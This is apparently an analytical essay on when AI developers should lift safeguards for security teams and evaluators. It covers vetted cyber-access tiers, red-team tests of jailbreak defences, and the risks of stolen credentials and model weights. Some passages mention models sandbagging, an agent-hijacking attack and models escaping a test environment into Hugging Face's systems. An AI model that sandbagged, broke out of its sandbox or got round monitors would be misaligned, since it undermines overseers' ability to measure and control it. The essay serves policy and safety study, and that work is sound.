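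Cost is the main obstacle. Cisco Talos warns that buying the necessary chips can take months and that most security teams have nobody who can run a large model. A team can instead rent capacity from a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, which Cisco Talos says will run a model the customer supplies without adding refusals. But dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity can bring back the provider's filters and the concerns about data. It is cheaper to use a hosted model for most work and send only the refused requests to a smaller model that the team controls. Cisco Talos also suggests that companies in one industry could pay for a shared model, although they would have to agree on rules for it, and a large attack could have them all trying to use it at once.

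PromptArmor also raises the possibility of hidden backdoors in models from abroad. Running GLM-5.2 locally keeps the logs away from its Chinese developer, but it doesn't prove that the model's analysis is sound. Checking the analysis takes time, which is a good reason to do it before an incident.

The other loss is outside oversight. Axios notes that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can do that for a model on someone's own hardware. Cisco Talos accepts that a security team's model needs safeguards and argues that the organisation should set them itself. That may work well in a large company with a separate audit team, but in a small one, the person who runs the model may also be the only person who could notice its misuse. If a developer grants no exceptions, security teams with money and expertise will still run their own unfiltered models, where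 the developer can't review what they do or cut them off, and other teams will go without.

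## The case for switching safeguards off when testing a model

If a model refuses a security team's request, the team can try another model. Evaluators cannot switch, because they need to find out what a particular model can do, often before its release. If that model is hosted, only its developer can remove the safeguards. Evaluators need the exception only during the test, so in that respect they ask for less than defenders do.

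### Measuring what a model can do

With safeguards on, a model that refuses to answer scores zero, as does one that doesn't know the answer, but the two cases call for different responses. Suppose evaluators ask a model a hundred questions about growing a dangerous virus and get no useful answers. If the model is ignorant, the developer needs few safeguards on this subject. If it is refusing, or a safety classifier is blocking its replies, the public's safety depends on those safeguards withstanding jailbreak attempts, and the developer needs to know how much harm would follow if they failed.

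*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems with testing only the product that customers use. Caps on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Testing only with safeguards on also makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, often helps evaluators tell a refusal from a real inability.

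Testing a model both with and without safeguards is more informative than testing it only one way. If the model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly without safeguards and only 2 with them, the safeguards are blocking nearly all the correct answers it could give, and the developer has good reason to find out how easily the safeguards break.

A helpful-only model can still score below its real ability. The evaluators may prompt it badly or give it poor tools, or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, gives a more reliable estimate of the model's maximum ability, so a serious capability test may need it in addition to removing refusals. The score also does not measure the risk of the released product, because it reflects what a thief or successful jailbreaker could do with the model, and ordinary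 customers can do much less.

### Testing the safeguards themselves

A test of safeguards has to leave on at least the one being tested. Inside knowledge helps the tester here. The best example is the work that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with OpenAI in May 2025. It covered the defences against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests.

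OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only model variants, access to its monitor's reasoning, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off selected safeguard layers so the testers could probe one part at a time. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, sometimes using a configuration OpenAI had built for the purpose.

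In response to AISI's dozen or more vulnerability reports, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. AISI found these errors by testing the whole product from end to end. A team that examined only the model or only the classifier could easily have missed them.

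AISI had advantages no criminal has, and OpenAI says that its access let it find failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching. Those failures may still matter, because many attackers can keep trying for months, while a test team has a few people and a deadline, and inside knowledge makes up for some of that difference. According to OpenAI, by the end of the testing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings during its development that a real attacker would probably have lost the account first. OpenAI does not say how many such jailbreaks remained. AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access but leaves the results to the companies' own posts.

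Some valuable testing can be done without an unfiltered endpoint. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) understand how the system was built, and CAISI then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. When CAISI combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time and could have given an intruder control of the computers the agent was using in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

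### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have no common terms for how much access a test involves. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), dual-use topics in the training data, outline of the safeguards; at least 20 business days |
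| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word, the classifiers' verdicts | Detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests; at least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full view of the model's internal activations, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, direct access to the classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, thresholds at which filters act; more than 20 business days |

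AL1 should catch obvious problems, and Charnock and colleagues think it may be enough for a minor update. AL2 suits a model with a large jump in ability. The word probabilities it provides, for instance, let an evaluator reach a firm estimate from fewer answers. AL3 can uncover backdoors and hidden abilities that no practical number of questions would reveal, so it makes most sense when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

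Providing a helpful-only model and switching off the classifiers both count as AL1, the lowest level of access. The scale measures how far an evaluator can see into the model, and the risk that most clearly increases with the level is commercial. Someone with word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and design, and someone with AL3 access might reconstruct some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, but that danger is already present at AL1, so a low level doesn't mean that little can go wrong.

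Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage the security risks with fairly ordinary measures. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through an interface. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each person did. Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators test a version customers never get.

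### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns some of this into a commitment for the companies that sign it. They must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code leaves largely undefined. Measure 3.5 also requires them to provide the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with their chains of thought, for outside monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the cost and the security risk are similar. This is a sensible interpretation, but not an explicit requirement of the Code.

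The appendices add that evaluators should test whether safeguards hold up under attack, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, however, AISI and Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

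### RUSI's framework for secure access

The most detailed proposal for controlling this access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Google, one of the companies that would have to grant the access, supported the project, although the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

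The report recommends that everyone involved agree on terms, perhaps by adopting AL1 to AL3. Developers and evaluators should develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access, and evaluators should request only the access a given test needs. Developers and evaluators should also collect data on what goes wrong and revise the framework accordingly. The report suggests hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, time limits on red-team access, a check of the evaluator's own security before work begins, and a duty to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a set number of hours.

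Agreeing on terms may be hard. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but put raw chains of thought and system prompts at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put them at AL1.

The main matrix in Hurel and colleagues' report rates types of access against types of risk. It rates the ability to alter a model's parameters as the most dangerous, and asking the model questions as one of the least. The matrix has no separate entry for a helpful-only model. Questioning a model that answers everything is surely riskier than questioning a guarded one, so a developer deciding whether to open an unfiltered endpoint should not rely on the low rating. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and expect to revise them. Like the taxonomy, the matrix is more useful for protecting the developer's model than for protecting the public from the model's answers. Google's support may not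 be the reason, since Charnock and colleagues, who worked on a research fellowship, have much the same emphasis.

In one of the report's examples, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Giving researchers access through an endpoint prevents this kind of leak because the parameters never leave the developer's servers, although someone could still leak the access credentials.

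### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a thorough test of the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a capability test with reduced refusals, came well before outsiders usually see a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo goes further, arguing that evaluators need the same access as employees because many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

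Anthropic and OpenAI both moved in this direction in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would get employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

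Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say that the redactions had happened. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, said that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

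The chair of a British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Redacting a working jailbreak from a report protects the public, but these redactions mainly kept information from competitors, and readers had to take more of the findings on trust.

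OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and may test versions of the model from different points in that run.
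- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is analysing OpenAI's from the inside. In January, Charnock and colleagues had said that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.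 OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may explain how any removal limits its conclusions. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

Some critics doubt that such evaluators can be independent at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The point about revocation is the most serious. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it takes no payment for these assessments, but METR depends on developers for access, and a nonprofit that loses access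 to a model can publish little about it.

Governments depend on developers for access too. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic gave the model to American organisations for testing before release but, for the first time, not to AISI. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners, so AISI missed the chance to examine in advance the kind of model this dispute is about. British officials worried that American companies were turning protectionist. The United States had briefly restricted exports of the previous version in June, but nobody has confirmed a connection. AISI did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, but its agreements with developers are voluntary,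 so it could not have insisted on testing Mythos 5.1.

These evaluators were all invited. Researchers who aren't risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if they test a model's safeguards in breach of the developer's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Safe harbours now exist mostly as contract terms. Hurel and colleagues list them among the provisions that a developer and an evaluator might agree on, and AISI got similar protection when OpenAI switched off its account bans. But a contract covers only evaluators the developer has already accepted, which excludes the researchers Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect.

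## The case for access graded by identity and purpose

Outside evaluators negotiate their access one contract at a time. There are far more security teams, so Anthropic and OpenAI have written standing rules for teams that apply for access. Both companies lift safeguards in steps, rather than having a model help everyone with hacking or help nobody. To reach each higher step, an applicant has to prove more about who it is, what it does and how well it protects itself.

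### Why developers grade access

Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work because defenders and attackers need the same skills. In June, Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its strongest model's hacking abilities.

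The text of a request is not enough to decide whether to allow it, so the developers look for other evidence. OpenAI calls its scheme "identity and trust-based". The company wants more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised, and it expects to widen access as its checks improve. A verified account is better evidence than the typed claims of authority that Campbell and colleagues studied.

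A developer can also restrict what the user gets back. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, runs the company's strongest model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask that model for an exploit. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a list of flaws could still help someone who submitted another company's code.

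### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has three access tiers, and each includes its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The middle tier is mainly for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
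| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Admitting a user to restricted access mostly changes the safeguards that apply to them rather than the model they use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 is open to the public with more safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted users.

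For Defense Access, an organisation verifies its business and describes its security work, while an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the stricter Red Team Access, an in-house team must prove that its employer has a real security programme, for example with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and supply professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic also asks for a list of the activities that the team cannot carry out in the tier below. Running a power grid does not qualify a company by itself, since most such companies need to defend the grid rather than attack it.

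Each tier has its own security conditions. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and new API keys, the strings programs use to identify themselves, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense users will need phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that won't work on a fake login page, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that software obtain short-lived credentials automatically. This partly answers the worry that an automated monitor needs permanent access, because the monitor keeps its access while any stolen credential soon expires.

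The two upper tiers already require phishing-resistant authentication, background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds malware protection on every device and single sign-on, which lets an organisation control all its staff's logins from one place. Anthropic's application checklist requires applicants to these tiers to replace their keys every seven days, but its setup instructions require them to turn keys off altogether. A cautious applicant would plan to work without keys.

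The limits of 75 and 25 cover only members of the team named in the application, and every account administrator counts toward them. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within it. The limits reduce the number of people who could misuse the access or have it stolen, but they do less to limit the amount of hacking, because one approved person can run many AI agents.

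By default, members may use the programme only for security work on their own code, products and infrastructure. To serve customers, they need separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the member's staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for defensive products if customers cannot steer them or see their raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Members who serve customers without approval can lose access.

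The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, but Anthropic does not explain whether officials can veto an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing, the company's earlier scheme for those who protect critical software, move into this tier without a new review for current models. Under an October version of its rules, Anthropic may count it against an applicant at any tier if someone could divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to share its access. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic now has to judge which applicants to trust, much as Abelson and colleagues had warned that exceptional access to encrypted data would force companies to decide which governments to trust.

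Every tier prohibits physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent, as well as the extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data mentioned earlier. The rule on malicious intent stops only people who state it. The programme's restriction to cybersecurity is a more useful limit, because someone who stole a member's account would still face Anthropic's safeguards on biology.

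Members also accept data retention unless they hold an exemption. Anthropic warns that even approved users may run into refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) overstates the arrangement when it describes closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's trusted-access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that fixes work. Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though it has made exceptions for a few individuals.

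Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but it leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest general models. A team with Blue alone therefore has to choose between the best model and one that refuses less. Red reduces refusals on the newest models too, and gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and on the newer models a user generally has to switch it on for each request as well. This is a sensible precaution because it keeps an analyst's ordinary work under ordinary safeguards. It would make less difference for a monitor, which would probably have the setting on all the time.

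According to OpenAI, individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. After an organisation submits a form, the company Persona verifies the business and OpenAI separately checks its eligibility. Red requires a separate decision and single sign-on.

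OpenAI's criteria are less specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security vendor can show more easily than a small one. It also says that buying its services does not guarantee admission.

Both tiers forbid using the model to compromise a system without permission or beyond the permission given. They also bar customer-facing use, for which OpenAI runs a separate partner programme.

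### What the completion rates show

OpenAI's comparison of removing filters with retraining, mentioned earlier, covered four configurations. The test requests included getting past a login, gaining higher privileges on a computer and building exploit chains, which use several flaws in sequence. OpenAI reports how often each configuration completed them:

| Configuration | Requests completed |
|---|---|
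| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, available through Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters for Blue users would let through one more of 200 such requests, because the model itself refused nearly all of them. Switching to GPT-5.6-Cyber would let another 186 through.

The filters may stop more than this result suggests, because OpenAI tested them in front of a model that was going to refuse anyway. OpenAI has not published results for the same filters in front of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which would show how much they stop by themselves. The result also depends on which requests are tested. On a different set of adversarial prompts, mentioned earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% with the production classifiers off. For work that the model doesn't refuse, such as reading an attack log,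 the filter may be the only obstacle, so Blue could make a large difference.

GPT-5.5-Cyber's 57.3% shows that refusal training is a matter of degree. OpenAI had trained that model to be permissive, but security researchers complained that it kept refusing them, so the company made the next model more permissive. One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a program that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts a browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while the other three configurations refused. Such a program is useful both to thieves and to red teams imitating them. A model that completes 95% of requests like these is hardly screening them, so safety depends on who has access and how the developer monitors them.

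The rates mostly measure how readily a model accepts tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests of skill, but OpenAI reports that it did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best on the harder of two exploit-writing tests under the standard limits. Poireault (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that the specialised model won at every task, but OpenAI's account contradicts this. A team that could get only Blue in August therefore gave up less ability than the gap between 2% and 95% suggests, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol would accept its task.

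To grade access, a developer can lift a filter for one account and restore it the same day. Changing how often a model refuses usually means training another version, guarding it and deciding who may use it. OpenAI uses both methods. Anthropic, which offers one underlying model under two names, seems to rely more on its filters.

### A further gate for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company at first limited it to a small number of approved customers, for fear of what it could do in the wrong hands. Even an organisation admitted to Red needs separate approval for the model, and OpenAI verifies its security setup before it can start. By default, the model's API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

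GPT-6 Cyber is more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber was rated "Critical". The score in the title comes from a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) adds that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel. OpenAI reported them to the software's owners, who fixed them.

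OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than the ordinary model and not intended to be significantly more capable. Defenders excluded from the top level of access now miss out on a more capable model as well as a more permissive one.

The company tightened its controls at the same time. Johnson reports stronger identity and account checks, extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests high-risk behaviour. OpenAI also trained the model to respect limits on which systems it may touch, partly with a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in. That training guards against misbehaviour by the model and also protects honest customers, since a tester whose agent enters the wrong network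 may be legally responsible for the damage.

### A small firm applies

A six-person firm that tests the networks of local clinics might want a model that will write exploits and, with a client's written permission, try them on that client's systems.

Anthropic requires the firm to apply for Red Team Access from an Enterprise or developer account. The firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Smaller firms that have none of these can use a separate route if they have been registered for at least a year, publish information about their testing services, and employ at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. They also need a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company founded less than a year ago could not use this route, even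 if its founders were excellent testers with strong records elsewhere.

The firm then has to attest to the security conditions. Banks routinely require background checks and company-controlled laptops, but a six-person firm may have to start paying for them. If the firm already meets the conditions for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits.

Red Team approval covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm cannot yet work for clinics. It must next register its testing as a managed service, name a security contact and get a company officer to sign off, which should take about a week. If Anthropic met both targets, the firm could begin client work after roughly three weeks, but Red Team reviews are running late. The clinics would receive reports that the staff had reviewed and would never use the model themselves.

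OpenAI's rules are harder for such a firm to interpret. OpenAI lists authorised penetration testing among the uses of Red, and permits work on systems a user does not own if the owner has explicitly authorised it. But it limits Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are exactly what the firm sells. Because this exclusion may apply, the firm could hardly rely on the permission to test its clients' systems.

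The safer route is the Daybreak partner programme. OpenAI offers partners a managed service much like Anthropic's, in which trained staff operate the model and customers receive the results. The firm submits an expression of interest, and OpenAI gets in touch if the proposed work is a good fit, but it promises neither admission nor a timetable. Specialist firms are eligible in principle, but a six-person firm with clinics to test next month cannot plan around an answer that may never come. Anthropic's process requires more paperwork but gives the firm a much better idea of the status of its application.

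### Developers as gatekeepers

An application like this one makes part of a firm's livelihood depend on its supplier's decision. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users, so what a company can buy without vetting is deliberately less capable. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* calls the members of Red an "inner circle". If the best testing comes to depend on these models, a developer's refusal could put a competent firm at a lasting disadvantage.

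The developers also compete with some of the businesses whose applications they judge. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and OpenAI sells tools that scan code and prepare fixes. Some Daybreak users feared that OpenAI would train rival products on their work, though Johnson reports that the company says they can opt out. There is no evidence that either company has rejected an applicant to protect its own sales. But an applicant would have trouble finding out, because Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected firm's remedy is to apply again after seven days.

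The developers reply, in part, that somebody has to decide who gets access. Opening the strongest models to everyone would leave that decision to people who want to misuse them, and closing them to everyone would deprive hospitals and power companies of the best available defence. Both companies let unsuccessful applicants use their general models, which can still review code and repair known flaws. Anthropic also relies on outside evidence such as professional certifications and accreditations, which makes its judgement of a testing firm less arbitrary than a private list of favoured customers would be.

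That is a good argument for restricting access, but a weaker one for letting developers decide who gets it. A professional body or a regulator could judge applicants by published criteria and hear appeals, and a firm would then need to qualify only once instead of satisfying each developer. But such a body might be slower than the two days that Anthropic aims for at its lowest tier. Government involvement does not remove the objection to developers' control, because a European grid operator that wants Specialized Access still has to satisfy an American company working with the American government, although Anthropic says it is trying to expand the number of eligible organisations abroad.

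### What vetting leaves unchecked

Vetting establishes that an organisation exists and does security work, but not that a particular attack is legitimate. An approved tester who has one clinic's permission can enter another clinic's address, and the text will look the same to the model. When in-house and government red teams apply, Anthropic has them confirm that someone authorises each test in advance, but it does not require them to submit each authorisation.

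The developers respond with monitoring after admission and, for GPT-6 Cyber, more frequent check-ins and training to stay within scope. The training helps keep the model within limits that an honest user has set correctly, but it does little about a user who lies, since the model learns its scope from that user. A developer could ask for proof that the client controls the target, for instance by having the client place a code on its website, as issuers of website security certificates often do. Neither company calls for this in its published rules. It would slow testers down and would not suit every system, but it would tie an exception to a particular target as well as to a trusted user.

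Admission also does little to secure the environment where the model runs. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted by Poireault, welcomed OpenAI's two tiers but argued that customers need to see what an agent can reach, and to divide their networks to contain any mistake. "That enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model," he said. Illumio sells products for dividing networks, but his argument has merit. Most of the conditions for joining either programme concern logins and devices, which help keep thieves out of an account but don't stop an agent with legitimate access from damaging a live system.

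OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test those boundaries regularly. It "strongly" encourages, but does not require, the use of a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. Anthropic requires limits on outgoing connections in its upper tiers, but accepts the applicant's word that they are in place. Even a careful customer may find isolation difficult. In July, OpenAI's own models got out of the company's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and a six-person firm is unlikely to build a stronger test environment.

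## How far an unfiltered endpoint resembles a decryption key

An escrow key and the login to an unfiltered endpoint are both unsafe outside a small, trusted group. Abelson and colleagues extended their argument about keys to systems that give the police readable data directly, such as automated access to a social network's records. But a key unlocks data that already exists, while a model endpoint does work for whoever is logged in. This difference affects what a thief gains, how long the gain lasts and who is harmed.

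### What a thief gets

A thief with a stolen escrow key and a recording of encrypted traffic can read both old and new messages on their own computer, where nobody will notice. Replacing the key doesn't protect messages already recorded.

A stolen endpoint credential, such as a password or an API key, lets the thief use a model from then on. Every request must pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can cap the number of requests, record them, compare them with the customer's usual work and cancel the credential. It can also make the model refuse more requests, as OpenAI does for accounts it rates as higher risk.

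These controls only help if someone uses them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) says that developers of closed models can restrict or block access "in theory". If a developer keeps no logs, or reads them a month late, a stolen credential may be nearly as hard to detect as a stolen key. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the contrast between open and closed models "less clean in practice", partly because customers can use some developers' fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's safeguards. The point is fair, though some of the contributors work for Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

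A stolen credential can also expose some old data. If the account keeps a history of past sessions, the thief may find attack logs or details of unrepaired flaws in it. That would be serious for one security team, but it would harm far fewer people than exposing every user of a messaging service. The developer can prevent it by storing its records where the account cannot access them.

### Where the endpoint is worse

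Cancelling a credential does not take back what the model has already written. Stolen messages cannot be taken back either, but they mostly harm the people they concern. A thief can use a working exploit against anyone who runs the affected software, and can copy or sell it.

Current models can produce such exploits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model found a flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran code inside it. The testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a real attacker would have needed to get past that as well. The model also found a flaw in server software that affected the latest release at the time. A thief who obtained something similar in an hour could keep using it until the software's owner fixed the flaw and users installed the fix. The developer's logs could help here by showing what the thief had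 received and which company to warn.

The victims also differ, because a stolen escrow key exposes people who use the service, some of whom could have chosen another one. A hospital attacked with the help of a stolen endpoint may have no connection with the developer or the security team that lost its password, so it cannot protect itself by changing supplier. The developer and the security team agreed to the exception but do not bear the hospital's losses, so both have reason to accept more risk than they would if they had to pay for the damage.

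### Stolen weights

The developer's controls depend on the model staying on the developer's servers. A thief who copied the model's weights (its parameters) could run it like any open-weight model, with no usage caps or logs, and the developer could not cancel access. A helpful-only model has no refusal training, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the weights can often remove it easily from models that have it.

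Stolen weights would therefore resemble a stolen escrow key much more closely, although they would not unlock anyone's old messages. The main remaining obstacle would be the need for computing power and expertise, which Tse and colleagues note is substantial for running and modifying the largest open-weight models. But they add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and give the modified model to people who could not have done it themselves.

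Customers can use an unfiltered endpoint without receiving the model's weights. A developer would take a much bigger risk by installing the unfiltered model in its customers' own data centres, even if it approved the same customers.

### How many accounts, and for how long

Suppose a developer gives n accounts unfiltered access, and thieves compromise each one with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that every account stays safe that year is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.5%, a figure chosen for illustration, that would be about 22% for 50 accounts and over 99% for 1,000.

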